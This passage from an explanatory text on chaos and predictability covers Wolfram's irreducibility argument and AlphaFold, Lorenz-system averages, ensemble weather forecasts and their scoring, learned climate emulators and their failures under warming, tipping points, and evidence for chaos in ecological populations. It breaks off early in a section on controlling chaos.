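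Predicting how a folded protein moves is harder. Its individual atoms follow chaotic paths, but biologists mostly want statistics, such as which shapes the protein takes, how much of the time it spends in each, and how quickly it switches. A surrogate could in principle learn these, but the data are scarce. Laboratory structures mostly show one shape, often in a frozen crystal, and simulating the others is slow. If a protein switches shape about once a millisecond, a simulation must cover roughly 100 switches to estimate the rate to within 10 per cent, which takes about 50 trillion steps. So a network trained on still structures may predict a protein's shape very well but have little information about its motion.

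### Do networks find only pockets of reducibility?

Wolfram's answer to whether AI could eventually answer every scientific question is "inevitably and firmly no". He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, but allows that networks can find some of the pockets of reducibility within irreducible systems. They may find pockets that people have missed, since a network can learn from molecular data as readily as people learn from what they see. Outside these pockets, he argues, simulation is the only option.

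He thinks AlphaFold has found such pockets, in the form of regularities in protein shape that nobody had noticed. He also points out that biologists want the right general shape, which is easier to predict than the exact position of every atom. The network's predictions agree well with experiment for proteins with simple structures, but often much less well for complicated ones.

In his own experiments, Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's pattern and had it continue new ones. It got the simple parts right but the complicated parts only roughly. Another network, which predicted the paths of three gravitating bodies directly from their starting positions and velocities, also did well only on simple paths. He counts this as evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

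A neural network's failure to predict a system is weak evidence that the system is computationally irreducible, because networks can also fail where a shortcut exists. After 63 steps of Rule 90, each cell is the sum of 64 starting cells, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, so a short program can calculate it directly. Networks are notoriously bad at learning such sums from examples. A network that uses only 63 of the 64 cells is still right only half the time, so getting close to the solution doesn't reduce its error during training. In Wolfram's three-body experiment, chaos alone could explain the network's failure, because even the most similar training examples are little help in predicting a new case. Wolfram says that sensitivity to the starting state is not the main issue, but his experiment doesn't separate the effects of chaos from those of computational irreducibility.

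The successes of learned surrogates don't refute computational irreducibility either, since it concerns exact results and surrogates give approximate ones. Nearly all surrogates for fluids still compute the flow step by step, with longer steps or coarser grids, and reservoir computers also work step by step. Both reduce the work by some factor but still have to go through the intermediate states. AlphaFold can skip those states only because it predicts the final folded structure and not the folding process.

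The argument is weak because it fits any result. If a network succeeds, it has found a pocket, and if it fails, the system is irreducible there. Wolfram acknowledges that nobody knows in advance how important the undiscovered pockets are or whether networks can find them. The fluid tests also show that a network may not be worth using even where a pocket exists. Kochkov and colleagues' network learned to exploit the high regularity of smooth flow in a square, but the pseudo-spectral solver exploited the same regularity, was at least as fast, and needed no training.

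## What stays predictable when the exact path does not?

Kochkov and colleagues' learned solver still produced the right statistics after its simulated flow had diverged from the true one. Many chaotic systems are similar in that their exact path soon becomes unpredictable, but the share of time they spend in each state is stable. Scientists can often work out how that share will shift when outside conditions change. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on 14 July ten years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

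### Averages on Lorenz's attractor

A simulation of Lorenz's three equations in ordinary 16-digit arithmetic loses the exact path after about 40 time units. By then, two simulations that started almost together are at unrelated points on the attractor. But if both run for thousands of time units, the average of Z is about 23.55 in each.

The averages agree because, in the long run, almost every path spends the same fraction of its time in each part of the attractor, and these fractions make up the system's long-run distribution. An average over time along one path equals an average over the whole distribution, so any long simulation can be used to estimate that average, even one that has left the true path. Warwick Tucker proved in 2002, partly by computer, that Lorenz's equations have a chaotic attractor with such a distribution. Nobody has proved this for models of the real atmosphere,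 so researchers check by comparing long runs.

Some facts about the averages follow directly from the equations. Z stays within a limited range, so its rate of change, XY − bZ, must average zero over a long run. The average of XY therefore equals b times the average of Z. The rate of change of X², 2σ(XY − X²), must also average zero, so the average of X² equals the average of XY. With b = 8/3 and an average Z of 23.55, the average of X² is 8/3 × 23.55, or 62.8, for almost every starting state.

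### Predicting a response instead of a path

If r, the strength of the heating, increases from 28 to 28.000001, the new path diverges from the old one within about 20 time units, even from the same starting state. The average of Z rises by about 1 for each unit added to r, so this change raises it by only about a millionth. A forecaster can predict how extra heating affects the average without predicting any single reversal of the flow.

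In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. Predictability of the first kind concerns what a system will do next, given its current state, as in daily weather forecasting. Predictability of the second kind concerns how a system's statistics respond to changed conditions, as in climate projection. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, warn against treating a climate projection as a weather forecast with a longer lead time, because a projection is not meant to predict any particular day.

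### Ensemble forecasts

Forecasters can also predict statistics from the initial state. An ensemble forecast does this in four steps:

1. Estimate the present state of the atmosphere many times, each time altering the observations at random within their known errors.
2. Add small disturbances in the patterns that will grow fastest over the next day or two. Purely random disturbances often die away at first, which would make the forecast look too certain.
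3. Run the model from every starting state, usually with small random changes to the model as well, since it is imperfect too.
4. Count the outcomes. If 15 of 50 runs bring more than 20 mm of rain to a town, the forecast chance is 30 per cent.

The machine-learning model FuXi-S2S, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead, instead adds random disturbances to its network's internal numbers, in patterns learned from past weather.

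The spread of an ensemble is the standard deviation of its members around their mean. A good ensemble is calibrated, so events with a forecast chance of 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time. The real weather then behaves like one more member, so over many forecasts the typical error of the ensemble mean should match the spread. According to *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), the ratio of spread to error was about one for both NeuralGCM's ensemble and ECMWF's.

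The continuous ranked probability score, on which ECMWF trains its AIFS ensemble, can also grade a finished forecast. Suppose a four-member ensemble gives 14, 16, 17 and 21 °C for a town, and the temperature turns out to be 18. The forecasts miss by 4, 2, 1 and 3 degrees, or 2.5 on average. The six possible pairs differ by 2, 3, 7, 1, 5 and 4 degrees, or 3.67 on average. The score is the first average minus half the second, 2.5 − 1.83 = 0.67 degrees, and lower is better. Here it is beside two worse ensembles:

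| Ensemble | Forecasts (°C) | Error of the mean | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 14, 16, 17, 21 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| Too certain | 14.5, 15, 15, 15.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.75 |
| Too vague | 5, 13, 21, 29 | 1.0 | 10.3 | 1.33 |

The vague ensemble has the same mean as the reasonable one, but it scores worse because its forecasts are spread too widely. One day's score is weak evidence of which ensemble is better, since the vague one would have scored better if the temperature had been 28 °C. Forecasters therefore average the score over hundreds of forecasts.

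A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who always gives the long-run odds for the date is perfectly calibrated but adds no information. An ensemble can also be calibrated for each place separately but wrong about the chance of events happening together. If two neighbouring valleys each have a 30 per cent chance of flooding, the chance that both flood could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent, and an emergency service needs to know that chance. Beucler and colleagues point out that machine-learning models trained on the ranked probability score often have this weakness, because developers usually apply the score to one variable at a time.

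### What the ocean adds

At longer lead times, a calibrated ensemble of forecasts spreads until it matches the long-run distribution for the season. Some forecasting skill remains beyond the limit for predicting day-to-day weather because parts of the climate system change slowly. Warming the top 2.5 metres of the sea by one degree takes as much heat as warming all the air above it by the same amount, so an unusually warm patch of ocean can persist for months and affect the weather throughout.

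The most useful example is El Niño, a warming of the eastern and central tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. It brings more rain to the central Pacific and the western Indian Ocean and less to Indonesia. Forecasters can often predict El Niño about six months ahead, though forecasts that start before the northern spring are less reliable. A seasonal forecast based on El Niño might put the chance of an unusually wet season at one in two instead of the usual one in three. Such a forecast will seem wrong half the time, so its value can be judged only over many seasons and places.

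Forecasting two to six weeks ahead is harder. Beucler and colleagues call this range a "predictability desert", because the atmosphere's starting state has lost most of its influence and the ocean's influence is still weak compared with day-to-day weather. They report that in ChaosBench, a public set of tests, models built for daily weather often did worse than long-run averages after about ten days. FuXi-S2S, which was designed for this range, did better. It extended useful forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of storms that moves eastward around the tropics over one to two months, from about 30 days to 36. Learned ocean models currently have useful skill up to about a year ahead.

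### How much will the planet warm?

A climate projection begins with a forcing, F, the change in the Earth's heat budget caused by something such as extra carbon dioxide. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre. As the surface warms by T degrees, the planet sends about αT more watts per square metre back to space. If C is the heat needed to warm the upper ocean by one degree, then

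C dT/dt = F − αT

Warming stops when the extra heat lost equals the extra heat trapped, at T = F/α. If only the temperature changed, α would be about 3.2 and doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3.9/3.2, or 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. These feedbacks, together with changes in clouds, reduce α to about 1.3 and raise the warming to 3 °C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. This range, which corresponds to α from about 1.6 down to 1.0, comes mainly from uncertainty about clouds, not from chaos.

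If two copies of the equation start at different temperatures, the difference between them shrinks by a factor of e^(−αt/C), whereas in a chaotic system a small difference would grow. For an upper ocean 70 metres deep, the difference falls by almost two-thirds every five years. Measuring today's temperature more accurately therefore does little to improve a projection for the year 2100, which depends mainly on future emissions and on α. The deep ocean, which this equation leaves out, takes centuries to adjust and delays the full warming.

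In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 warming projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations within the statistical uncertainty. The projections also depended on guesses about future emissions, and errors in those guesses are not errors in modelling the climate. When the group adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual forcing, 14 matched. For example, the middle scenario that James Hansen published in 1988 projected warming roughly 50% faster than what occurred, largely because he assumed higher emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons than there turned out to be. The comparison is good evidence that the models get the global average about right, but much weaker evidence that they can predict rainfall in a particular region.

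### The spread that remains in a perfect model

Even with a perfect model and exactly known emissions, a range of climates would be possible over a few decades. Modellers measure this range with a large ensemble, running one climate model dozens of times with identical forcing but starting states that may differ by only 10⁻¹⁴ degrees. The weather in the runs soon becomes unrelated, and each run is a history that the same climate could have produced.

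Suppose a town's average winter temperature varies by about 2 °C from year to year, independently each winter, around a steady warming of 0.3 °C per decade. A straight line fitted to n winters has an uncertainty in its slope of 2√(12/n³) degrees a year. Over 30 winters, that uncertainty amounts to about 1.3 °C, more than the 0.9 °C of real warming, so about a quarter of such towns would show a cooling trend. Global average temperature varies by only about 0.1 °C from year to year, so its 30-year trend is uncertain by about 0.06 °C.

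An observed local trend can differ from a model's average without the model being wrong. A city planning flood defences or heating for the next 30 years must prepare for the whole range of possible trends, because better models will not remove that range.

### Can learned emulators handle a climate they have never seen?

Large ensembles take a great deal of computing, so researchers have built climate emulators, surrogate models that simulate weather for decades or centuries. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, advances the atmosphere in six-hour steps and simulates about 1,500 years a day. It corrects each step so that the total amounts of dry air and water balance exactly. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained one version on ERA5 and another on SHiELD, a physics-based model from a US government laboratory. They ran both versions from 1940 to 2020 with observed sea temperatures.

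The difference between two SHiELD runs that are identical except for their starting states is a fair standard for an emulator, which should not be expected to match one run better than another run does. Over a ten-year test period, the errors in the average climate of the emulator ACE2 were mostly 1.1 to 1.5 times that difference. Chance in training also mattered, since one of four networks trained on SHiELD in the same way, but from different random starting values, followed the long-term trends much less well than the others.

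When Watt-Meyer and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the sea warm as it had in reality, the neural network ACE2 failed to reproduce much of the warming near the surface. Most of that warming should have remained, because it comes mainly from the sea. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature had risen together throughout the training data, so the network could not separate their effects.

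*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from six groups in an international comparison. The models had to train only on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then simulate 1979 to 2024 from sea temperatures and sea ice. The organisers withheld carbon dioxide because it rises so steadily that a network can use it to tell the date and memorise when past El Niños happened. Most of the emulators matched average conditions better than the physics-based model in the comparison, but they had an advantage because they were both trained on ERA5 and scored against it. Several also warmed too slowly, including the AIMIP version of ACE2.

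The hardest test raised all sea temperatures by 2 or 4 °C, far beyond anything in the training data. Physics-based models agree that land should then warm more than the sea, because dry ground cannot cool itself much by evaporation. The emulators gave very different answers:

| Models | Response to a uniformly warmer sea |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Land warms more than sea, as expected |
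| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Land warms, but no more than sea |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Sea air warms too little and parts of the land cool |

NeuralGCM's physical equations may not explain its success, because DLESyM also did well and is a pure neural network. DLESyM may have had help from its inputs, though. It fills the gaps in the sea-temperature map by extending values across the continents, and the test raised those values too, so the network also received warmer temperatures over land. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 fill the gaps with a constant that the test left unchanged. Henn and colleagues note that this difference does not explain all the results. In the 2023 tests, only 22 of NeuralGCM's 37 forty-year runs stayed stable, and its response was plausible when the sea was 1 or 2 °C warmer but not when it was 4 °C warmer.

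Machine-learning models of the atmosphere reproduce some responses to warming better than others. Zhang (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, raised sea temperatures by 2 °C in ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle, and global rainfall increased by roughly the 3 per cent per degree that physics-based models predict. Zhang suggests that the models could learn this response from today's weather, since warm air holds more water than cold air and very moist air produces much more rain. The heat budget was less realistic. In cBottle, a warmer planet gained heat overall instead of losing it, which means a negative α in the energy-balance equation and would produce runaway warming if the sea could respond.

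*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) reports that NeuralGCM matched regional trends about as well as physics-based models or better, but that even within the observed record it missed the drying of the south-western United States and parts of South America. *CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) describes an emulator that runs 350 times faster than the model it copies but is too cold near the poles when the sea is warmer than in its training data.

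Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, largely solved the problem for one emulator by changing its training data. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the sea warmed by one degree a year. Every 30 days they reset carbon dioxide to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value, so that it no longer rose in step with sea temperature. A version of ACE trained partly on these runs reproduced SHiELD's response to a sea 4 °C warmer with a typical error of 0.22 °C. It also responded to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide at about the right pace, whereas an earlier version had jumped to the final climate within about 90 days. The new version used fewer years of training data than either of its predecessors.

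No one could collect such data from the real atmosphere, where carbon dioxide never jumps at random. The emulator therefore learns about unfamiliar climates from SHiELD, including any errors in how SHiELD simulates clouds. According to Beucler and colleagues, tests like these show that an emulator matches its reference model, not that it matches the Earth. Emulators can reduce the computing needed for large ensembles, but they currently do little to narrow the range of α.

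### Where the statistics fail too

Some systems have more than one long-run distribution. When r is between about 24.06 and 24.74, Lorenz's equations have a chaotic attractor and two stable states of steady overturning. At r = 24.4, a simulation that starts close enough to steady overturning settles there with Z at 23.4, while Z averages about 20 in a simulation on the chaotic attractor. The initial state therefore determines which long-run statistics apply.

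A tipping point occurs when a slow change in conditions removes the state that a system has been in. A simple example is

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

where h is a slowly rising forcing. At h = 0 the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1. If it begins at −1, a rising h pushes it gradually to about −0.63 at h = 0.38, but at h = 0.385 that resting state disappears and x moves to about 1.15. Lowering h back to 0.38 does not undo the change. The system returns only when h falls below −0.385. A forecaster who extended the gradual trend would have missed all this.

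A system may give some warning before it jumps. Near its resting state, it recovers from a small push at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 at h = 0, 0.85 at h = 0.30 and 0.19 at h = 0.38. Recovery becomes about ten times slower before the jump, so researchers look for slower recovery in real data. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used such signs to estimate that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water northwards, will collapse around the middle of this century, with a range from 2025 to 2095. In 2021 the IPCC had expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The Ditlevsens' estimate assumes that sea temperature in one region tracks the strength of the circulation and that the circulation obeys an equation like the one above. Random disturbances can also make a system jump early, and if the forcing changes quickly, the jump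 can come before the warning signs appear.

An emulator can change abruptly when the system it imitates would not. Clark and colleagues ran their emulator for 1,000 years in each of four constant climates. Three runs remained stable. The fourth looked stable for 500 years, but in year 506 water in the stratosphere almost vanished, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. Clark and colleagues have not found the cause.

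The frequency of rare events is hard to estimate even in a stable climate. An event that happens on average once in 1,000 years has a 96 per cent chance of being absent from a 40-year record. It would occur about four times in 4,000 simulated years, so the estimate of its frequency would still be uncertain by about 50 per cent. An emulator as fast as ACE2 could simulate 100,000 years in a little over two months and reduce that uncertainty to 10 per cent. But simulating more years would not correct a model that makes the strongest storms too weak, and no observational record is long enough to reveal the error.

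In a changing climate, the past is also a poor guide to the odds. Suppose summer temperatures in a region follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and warming raises the average by 1 °C. A summer hot enough to occur once in 100 years before the warming would then occur about once in 11 years. Odds calculated from a century of records that spanned the warming would be wrong for both the old climate and the new one.

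## Are real ecosystems chaotic, and how far ahead can populations be forecast?

Ecologists usually lack well-tested equations like those behind weather and climate models, so they must judge whether a population is chaotic from counts alone, often of one species over a few dozen years. With better methods, they now find chaos in about a third of a large sample of records, mostly of plankton and insects, though for decades most of them concluded that wild populations are almost never chaotic. Chaos is only one of several reasons why ecological forecasts fail.

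### May's population model

The logistic map, which has an exact solution at its highest growth rate, owes its fame to the ecologist Robert May. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, used it for insects that breed once a season and die before their young mature, as many crop pests do. In its general form the map is

x → ax(1−x)

where a is the growth rate of a small population. The population has an equilibrium at x = 1 − 1/a, and each generation multiplies a small deviation from it by 2 − a. At a = 2.8 the multiplier is −0.8. A population that is slightly too large one year is slightly too small the next, but by less, and it settles down. At a = 3.2 the multiplier is −1.2, so each overshoot is bigger than the last until the population alternates between two values.

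| Growth rate a | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | Settles at 0.643 |
| 3.2 | Alternates between 0.513 and 0.799 |
| 3.5 | Repeats four values: 0.875, 0.383, 0.827, 0.501 |
| 3.57 to 4 | Usually irregular, with narrow windows of regular cycles |

May's paper gave ecologists an explanation for erratic populations other than bad weather or counting errors. They began looking for chaos in old records almost at once, but according to Quanta Magazine (2022), only about 10 per cent of the populations they examined seemed chaotic, and the idea had gone out of fashion by the mid-1990s. In 2007 Richard Sibly and three colleagues found one chaotic series among 634.

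### How to look for chaos in a list of counts

A count of one species leaves out most of the state. Suppose there are 1,000 hares this year. Their number next year depends on how many lynxes are hunting them, which nobody has recorded. But if there were 2,000 hares last year, lynxes are probably common, and if there were 500, they are probably scarce. Several past counts of hares can stand in for the missing count of lynxes. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that if a system is deterministic and the data are exact, enough successive values of one variable almost always reconstruct the full state.

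Ecologists can then estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow, in four steps:

1. Describe each moment in the record by its last few counts.
2. For each moment, fit a linear formula that predicts the next count, giving most weight to other moments that resembled this one.
3. Take the slopes of the formula, which show how much a small change in the counts would alter the next one.
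4. Multiply the slopes along the whole record, take the logarithm and divide by the number of steps.

If one past count is enough, the calculation is

λ ≈ (1/T) (ln|s₁| + ln|s₂| + … + ln|s_T|)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the slopes at the T steps. For the logistic map started at 0.3 with a = 4, the first five slopes are 1.6, −2.72, −0.30, −3.95 and 3.82. Ignoring signs, their product is 19.8, so the estimate is ln(19.8)/5, or 0.60, not far from the true value of 0.69. With several lagged counts, each step has a matrix of slopes and the method multiplies the matrices.

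Real records give only estimated slopes. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* notes that estimating a Lyapunov exponent precisely takes at least 10,000 counts, or more than 800 years of monthly sampling. A test for chaos needs only the exponent's sign, which takes far fewer counts to estimate.

Three researchers in Santa Cruz, California, checked how often such tests go wrong. Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, simulated populations with 37 models whose behaviour they knew, added realistic noise, kept the records short and applied six tests. Here are three of them:

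| Test | Chaotic series it missed | Other series it called chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slopes, as above | 29% | 4% |
| Direct method | 8% | 66% |
| Chaos decision tree | 73% | 2% |

The direct method finds pairs of similar moments and measures how fast they diverge. Random shocks also drive similar moments apart, so the method can give a false sign of chaos. Using fitted slopes can miss real chaos, because counting errors blur the fit. Chaos is also hidden when the gap between counts is longer than the Lyapunov time, because a chaotic population then looks random.

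Seasons can cause a test to miss chaos or to detect it falsely. A strong yearly cycle may account for so much of the change in a population that the test overlooks the irregular remainder. If spring comes early in some years, populations that look alike in February can differ by March, which can look like chaos. The fitted-slope method coped well with simulated seasons. But seasons can also change the dynamics themselves. In the model described in *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings*, random variation in water temperature caused chaos in a community that would otherwise have settled down, while strong temperature swings sometimes forced the community into a regular cycle.

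### Chaos in bottles and tanks

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems. Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating chaos and complex dynamics in an insect population*, give the full account of an experiment with flour beetles that they had first announced in 1997. Flour beetles eat their own eggs and pupae. The group modelled this with three numbers, the feeding larvae L, the pupae and similar stages P, and the adults A, which change every two weeks as follows:

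L → bA exp(−c₁L − c₂A)

P → L(1 − m)

A → P exp(−cA) + A(1 − d)

Here b is the number of new larvae per adult before cannibalism, m and d are death rates, and c₁, c₂ and c measure how readily beetles eat the young. In undisturbed cultures c is about 0.0047, so 63 per cent of pupae survive among 100 adults. At c = 0.35, 3 per cent would survive among ten adults.

The model predicted that if 96 per cent of adults died every two weeks, raising c would take the population from a steady state through regular and nearly regular cycles to chaos, and then to a six-week cycle at c = 1. The researchers kept 24 cultures in half-pint milk bottles, counted every beetle every two weeks for 80 weeks, and added or removed adults to impose the chosen values. The populations changed much as the model predicted, and its three equations explained at least 90 per cent of the variation.

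To measure how sure they could be of the chaos, Dennis and colleagues then made 2,000 artificial data sets by reshuffling the model's errors, and refitted the model to each. In one treatment, more than 83 per cent of the fits were chaotic and the rest gave long cycles. The experiment is strong evidence that chaos can occur in living populations, but weaker evidence that it is common in nature. The undisturbed cultures approached a steady state, and chaos appeared only when the researchers imposed the high death rate and changed how many young beetles reached adulthood.

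Strictly speaking, no population of whole animals can be chaotic. In *Lattice Effects Observed in Chaotic Dynamics of Experimental Populations*, Henson, Costantino and colleagues point out that a bounded population has finitely many possible sizes, so under a deterministic rule it must end in a cycle. The same happens to the logistic map when it is calculated with a fixed number of digits. Random births and deaths complicate the question further. In a later paper, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues proposed keeping the word "chaos" for deterministic systems and asking instead how strongly an underlying chaotic rule shapes a noisy population.

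The most realistic laboratory evidence comes from a plastic tank with 90 litres of Baltic Sea water and a layer of sediment. *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) analysed 2,319 days of data from the tank, which held bacteria, algae, the small animals that grazed on them, and predators of those animals. Researchers counted the organisms twice a week, which gave 690 data points for each group. Although the temperature, salinity and daily light cycle were kept steady, the populations rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more.

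Forecasts from a neural network fitted to the counts explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in most groups a few days ahead, but far less after 15 to 30 days. They were also better than those from the best linear model. The direct method gave similar exponents for all nine quantities it could be applied to, averaging 0.057 per day. Because that method can mistake noise for chaos, Benincà and colleagues also calculated an exponent from the fitted network and got 0.04, with a lower bound of 0.03. The second estimate is more convincing, but it depends on the network describing the food web well, and the experiment used only one tank.

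The evidence for chaos is less clear in smaller systems. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* describes experiments in which each species of single-celled flagellate was kept alone in a vessel with a steady flow of nutrients. Almost all the populations fluctuated irregularly, but only two experiments had clearly positive Lyapunov exponents. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reanalyzes the biologist Georgy Gause's experiments with one predator and one prey. Replicates with similar starting numbers often diverged quickly, and the paper concludes that chaos, nonlinearity and randomness each made the populations harder to predict.

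### A third of the field records

To look for chaos in wild populations, Rogers, Johnson and Munch began with a public database of 4,471 time series. They kept the 172 that were long and accurate enough to test, which covered 138 kinds of organism and had 30 to 197 counts each. A test based on fitted slopes classified 58 of them, or 34 per cent, as chaotic. The other two tests that had performed well enough classified 41 and 51 per cent as chaotic.

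| Group | Series | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Plant plankton | 21 | 81% |
| Animal plankton | 13 | 77% |
| Insects | 21 | 43% |
| Bony fish | 17 | 29% |
| Birds | 62 | 18% |
| Mammals | 38 | 16% |

Most earlier surveys had assumed that next year's population depends only on this year's, according to a fixed formula. To test the effect of this assumption, the three researchers limited their own method to one past count, and the share of series classified as chaotic fell from 34 to 9.9 per cent. With the older formulas it fell to 6 per cent or less. Under these restrictions, the effects of unrecorded predators, food and weather looked like noise. Short records had also hidden chaos: when the researchers cut the chaotic series to their last 30 counts, 42 per cent were no longer classified as chaotic. Quanta Magazine quotes the ecologist Aaron King, who had worked on the beetle data, as saying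 that the group looked for chaos "in a more sensible way".

The figure of one third depends heavily on plankton, however. All but one of the 34 plankton series came from a single stretch of sea, where currents could carry patches of plankton past the sampling station and make it look as if the population had changed. Without plankton, 31 of 138 series were chaotic (22 per cent), or 12 of 57 (21 per cent) if each location counts once. To address the problem of currents, the researchers tested 34 series of animal plankton from three lakes, and 47 per cent were chaotic. The test also misses chaotic series more often than it wrongly classifies others as chaotic. If its error rates on simulated data hold for real populations, the true share among the 172 series is (0.34 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04), or about 45 per cent.

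Some critics doubt that a positive exponent shows what causes a population's wild fluctuations. *Structural Perturbations to Population Skeletons* argues that outside disturbances, interacting with a population's internal structure, can produce chaotic-looking data even under conditions where the population would be steady without them. An exponent estimated from 30 or 100 counts also describes only the period those counts cover. Rogers, Johnson and Munch accept that they may not be able to tell whether a population is chaotic in the long run. Their results make the old claim that chaos is almost absent from nature very hard to defend, but how common it is remains uncertain by a factor of about two.

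### Horizons in days and in generations

Populations in the plankton tank could be forecast 15 to 30 days ahead, about as far as the weather. Benincà and colleagues equate this to 5 to 15 generations, depending on the species, and suggest that the same may hold for many other food webs. Laboratory communities of faster-breeding microbes had Lyapunov exponents of 0.08 to 0.20 per day, or Lyapunov times of 5 to 12 days, compared with roughly 14 to 33 days for the plankton.

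If the rule of 5 to 15 generations held everywhere, fish that mature at four years old would be predictable for 20 to 60 years. Larger animals are probably predictable for fewer generations. Rogers, Johnson and Munch found that among chaotic populations the Lyapunov exponent scales as body mass to the power of about −0.15, so an animal a million times heavier has a Lyapunov time about eight times longer. But generation time grows roughly as the fourth root of mass, which makes it about 32 times longer. The heavier animal's horizon would therefore be only one to four generations. Few records of large animals are long enough to check this.

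The forecast horizon also depends on the accuracy of the counts. Errors growing at 0.057 per day increase only 2.4-fold in 15 days and 5.5-fold in 30, so the forecasts for the tank must have started with errors of about a fifth to two-fifths of the populations' normal range. If chaos were the only obstacle, a tenfold improvement in the counts and the model would add about 40 days to the horizon, and tracking the tank would take only about one new bit of data every 12 days for each direction in which errors grow at that rate.

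Random births and deaths limit that improvement. If 100 beetle larvae each have a 79 per cent chance of surviving the next two weeks, the number of survivors will typically be 79 give or take 4, even with a perfect count of the larvae. This randomness matters much less for a million organisms than for 100.

### What ecologists can forecast anyway

Over short periods, the chaotic series in the 2022 survey were somewhat more predictable than the others. Much of their variation followed a rule, so recent counts helped predict the next one. Chaotic populations can also cycle almost regularly for a time. King, Costantino and colleagues (2003), in *Anatomy of a chaotic attractor*, found such near-cycles in the beetle data where the model had predicted them.

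Totals across many species are easier to forecast than individual species. In *Intermittent instability is widespread in plankton communities*, Rogers, Munch and colleagues (2023) studied monthly records from 17 lakes and four marine sites. They found chaos in 52 per cent of the series for single species, 42 per cent of those for functional groups such as small grazers, and 7 per cent of those for total plant or animal plankton. Broader groups were also more predictable. A lake manager can therefore expect better forecasts of the total amount of algae than of which species will dominate.

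In the same study, small disturbances grew fastest in spring, when plankton populations were expanding, and forecasts tended to be worse when disturbances were growing. Disturbances also grew in at least one month in more than half of the non-chaotic series. Forecasters could use these patterns to decide when to count more often, since adding new counts to a model extends how far ahead it can usefully forecast plankton.

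The proportions of rare and common species in a community may stay steady even though the abundance of each species is unpredictable. Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024), in *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, simulated communities in which species interacted strongly and immigration prevented extinction. Each species switched almost at random between long periods of rarity and short periods of abundance, but the overall proportions of rare and common species hardly changed. These proportions resembled those of real marine plankton, though only qualitatively.

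### How much of the blame belongs to chaos?

Chaos probably doesn't limit forecasts much for most large animals. More than 80 per cent of the bird and mammal series showed no chaos, though the test may have missed some cases, and ecologists still can't forecast most of these populations decades ahead. Missing data are a more obvious obstacle. A typical record covers one species, counted once a year with substantial error, and includes nothing about its food, predators or diseases.

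Outside shocks also limit how far ahead populations can be forecast. On Tatoosh Island, off the coast of Washington State, mussel beds repeatedly build up and then collapse. *Complex Population Dynamics in Mussels Arising from Density-Linked Stochasticity* points to large waves as a central cause of the collapses, although their seemingly regular timing could suggest an internal cycle. Next winter's storms can't be predicted from even a long, accurate record of the mussels, so ecologists can't forecast the date of a collapse further ahead than the weather can be forecast. Beyond that, they can only estimate the odds of one.

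Species also evolve, so a rule fitted to past data can go out of date. Ordinary genetic drift, the chance variation in which individuals leave offspring, averages out in large populations. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* describes much larger swings in genotype frequencies, which arise when individuals of the same genotype do well or badly together. These swings do not average out in the same way, and chaos is one of several possible causes. Ecologists know little about how much evolution shortens their forecasts, partly because the cleanest experiments exclude it. The beetle researchers, for example, replaced the adults in their bottles with beetles from separate stocks at every other count to stop the populations from evolving.

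## Can a chaotic system be steered with small, well-timed pushes?

A small change to a chaotic system grows just as a small error does. In the logistic map with a growth rate of 4, differences double each year on average, so altering the population by a millionth of the habitat's capacity would completely change its size about 20 years later. People could use this growth to get large effects from weak pushes if they can predict where a push will lead. Such predictions fail beyond the forecast horizon, so practical methods use many small pushes and measure the system again before each one.

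### Holding an unstable orbit

The best-known method comes from Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*. It relies on unstable periodic orbits, repeating patterns that a system would follow for ever if it started exactly on one, but that it leaves after the slightest disturbance. A pencil balanced on its point is in a similar position. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many of these orbits, and the system keeps wandering close to each of them. The method has six steps:

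1. Record one measurable quantity for a long time and rebuild the state from its successive values, as ecologists do with counts of a single species.
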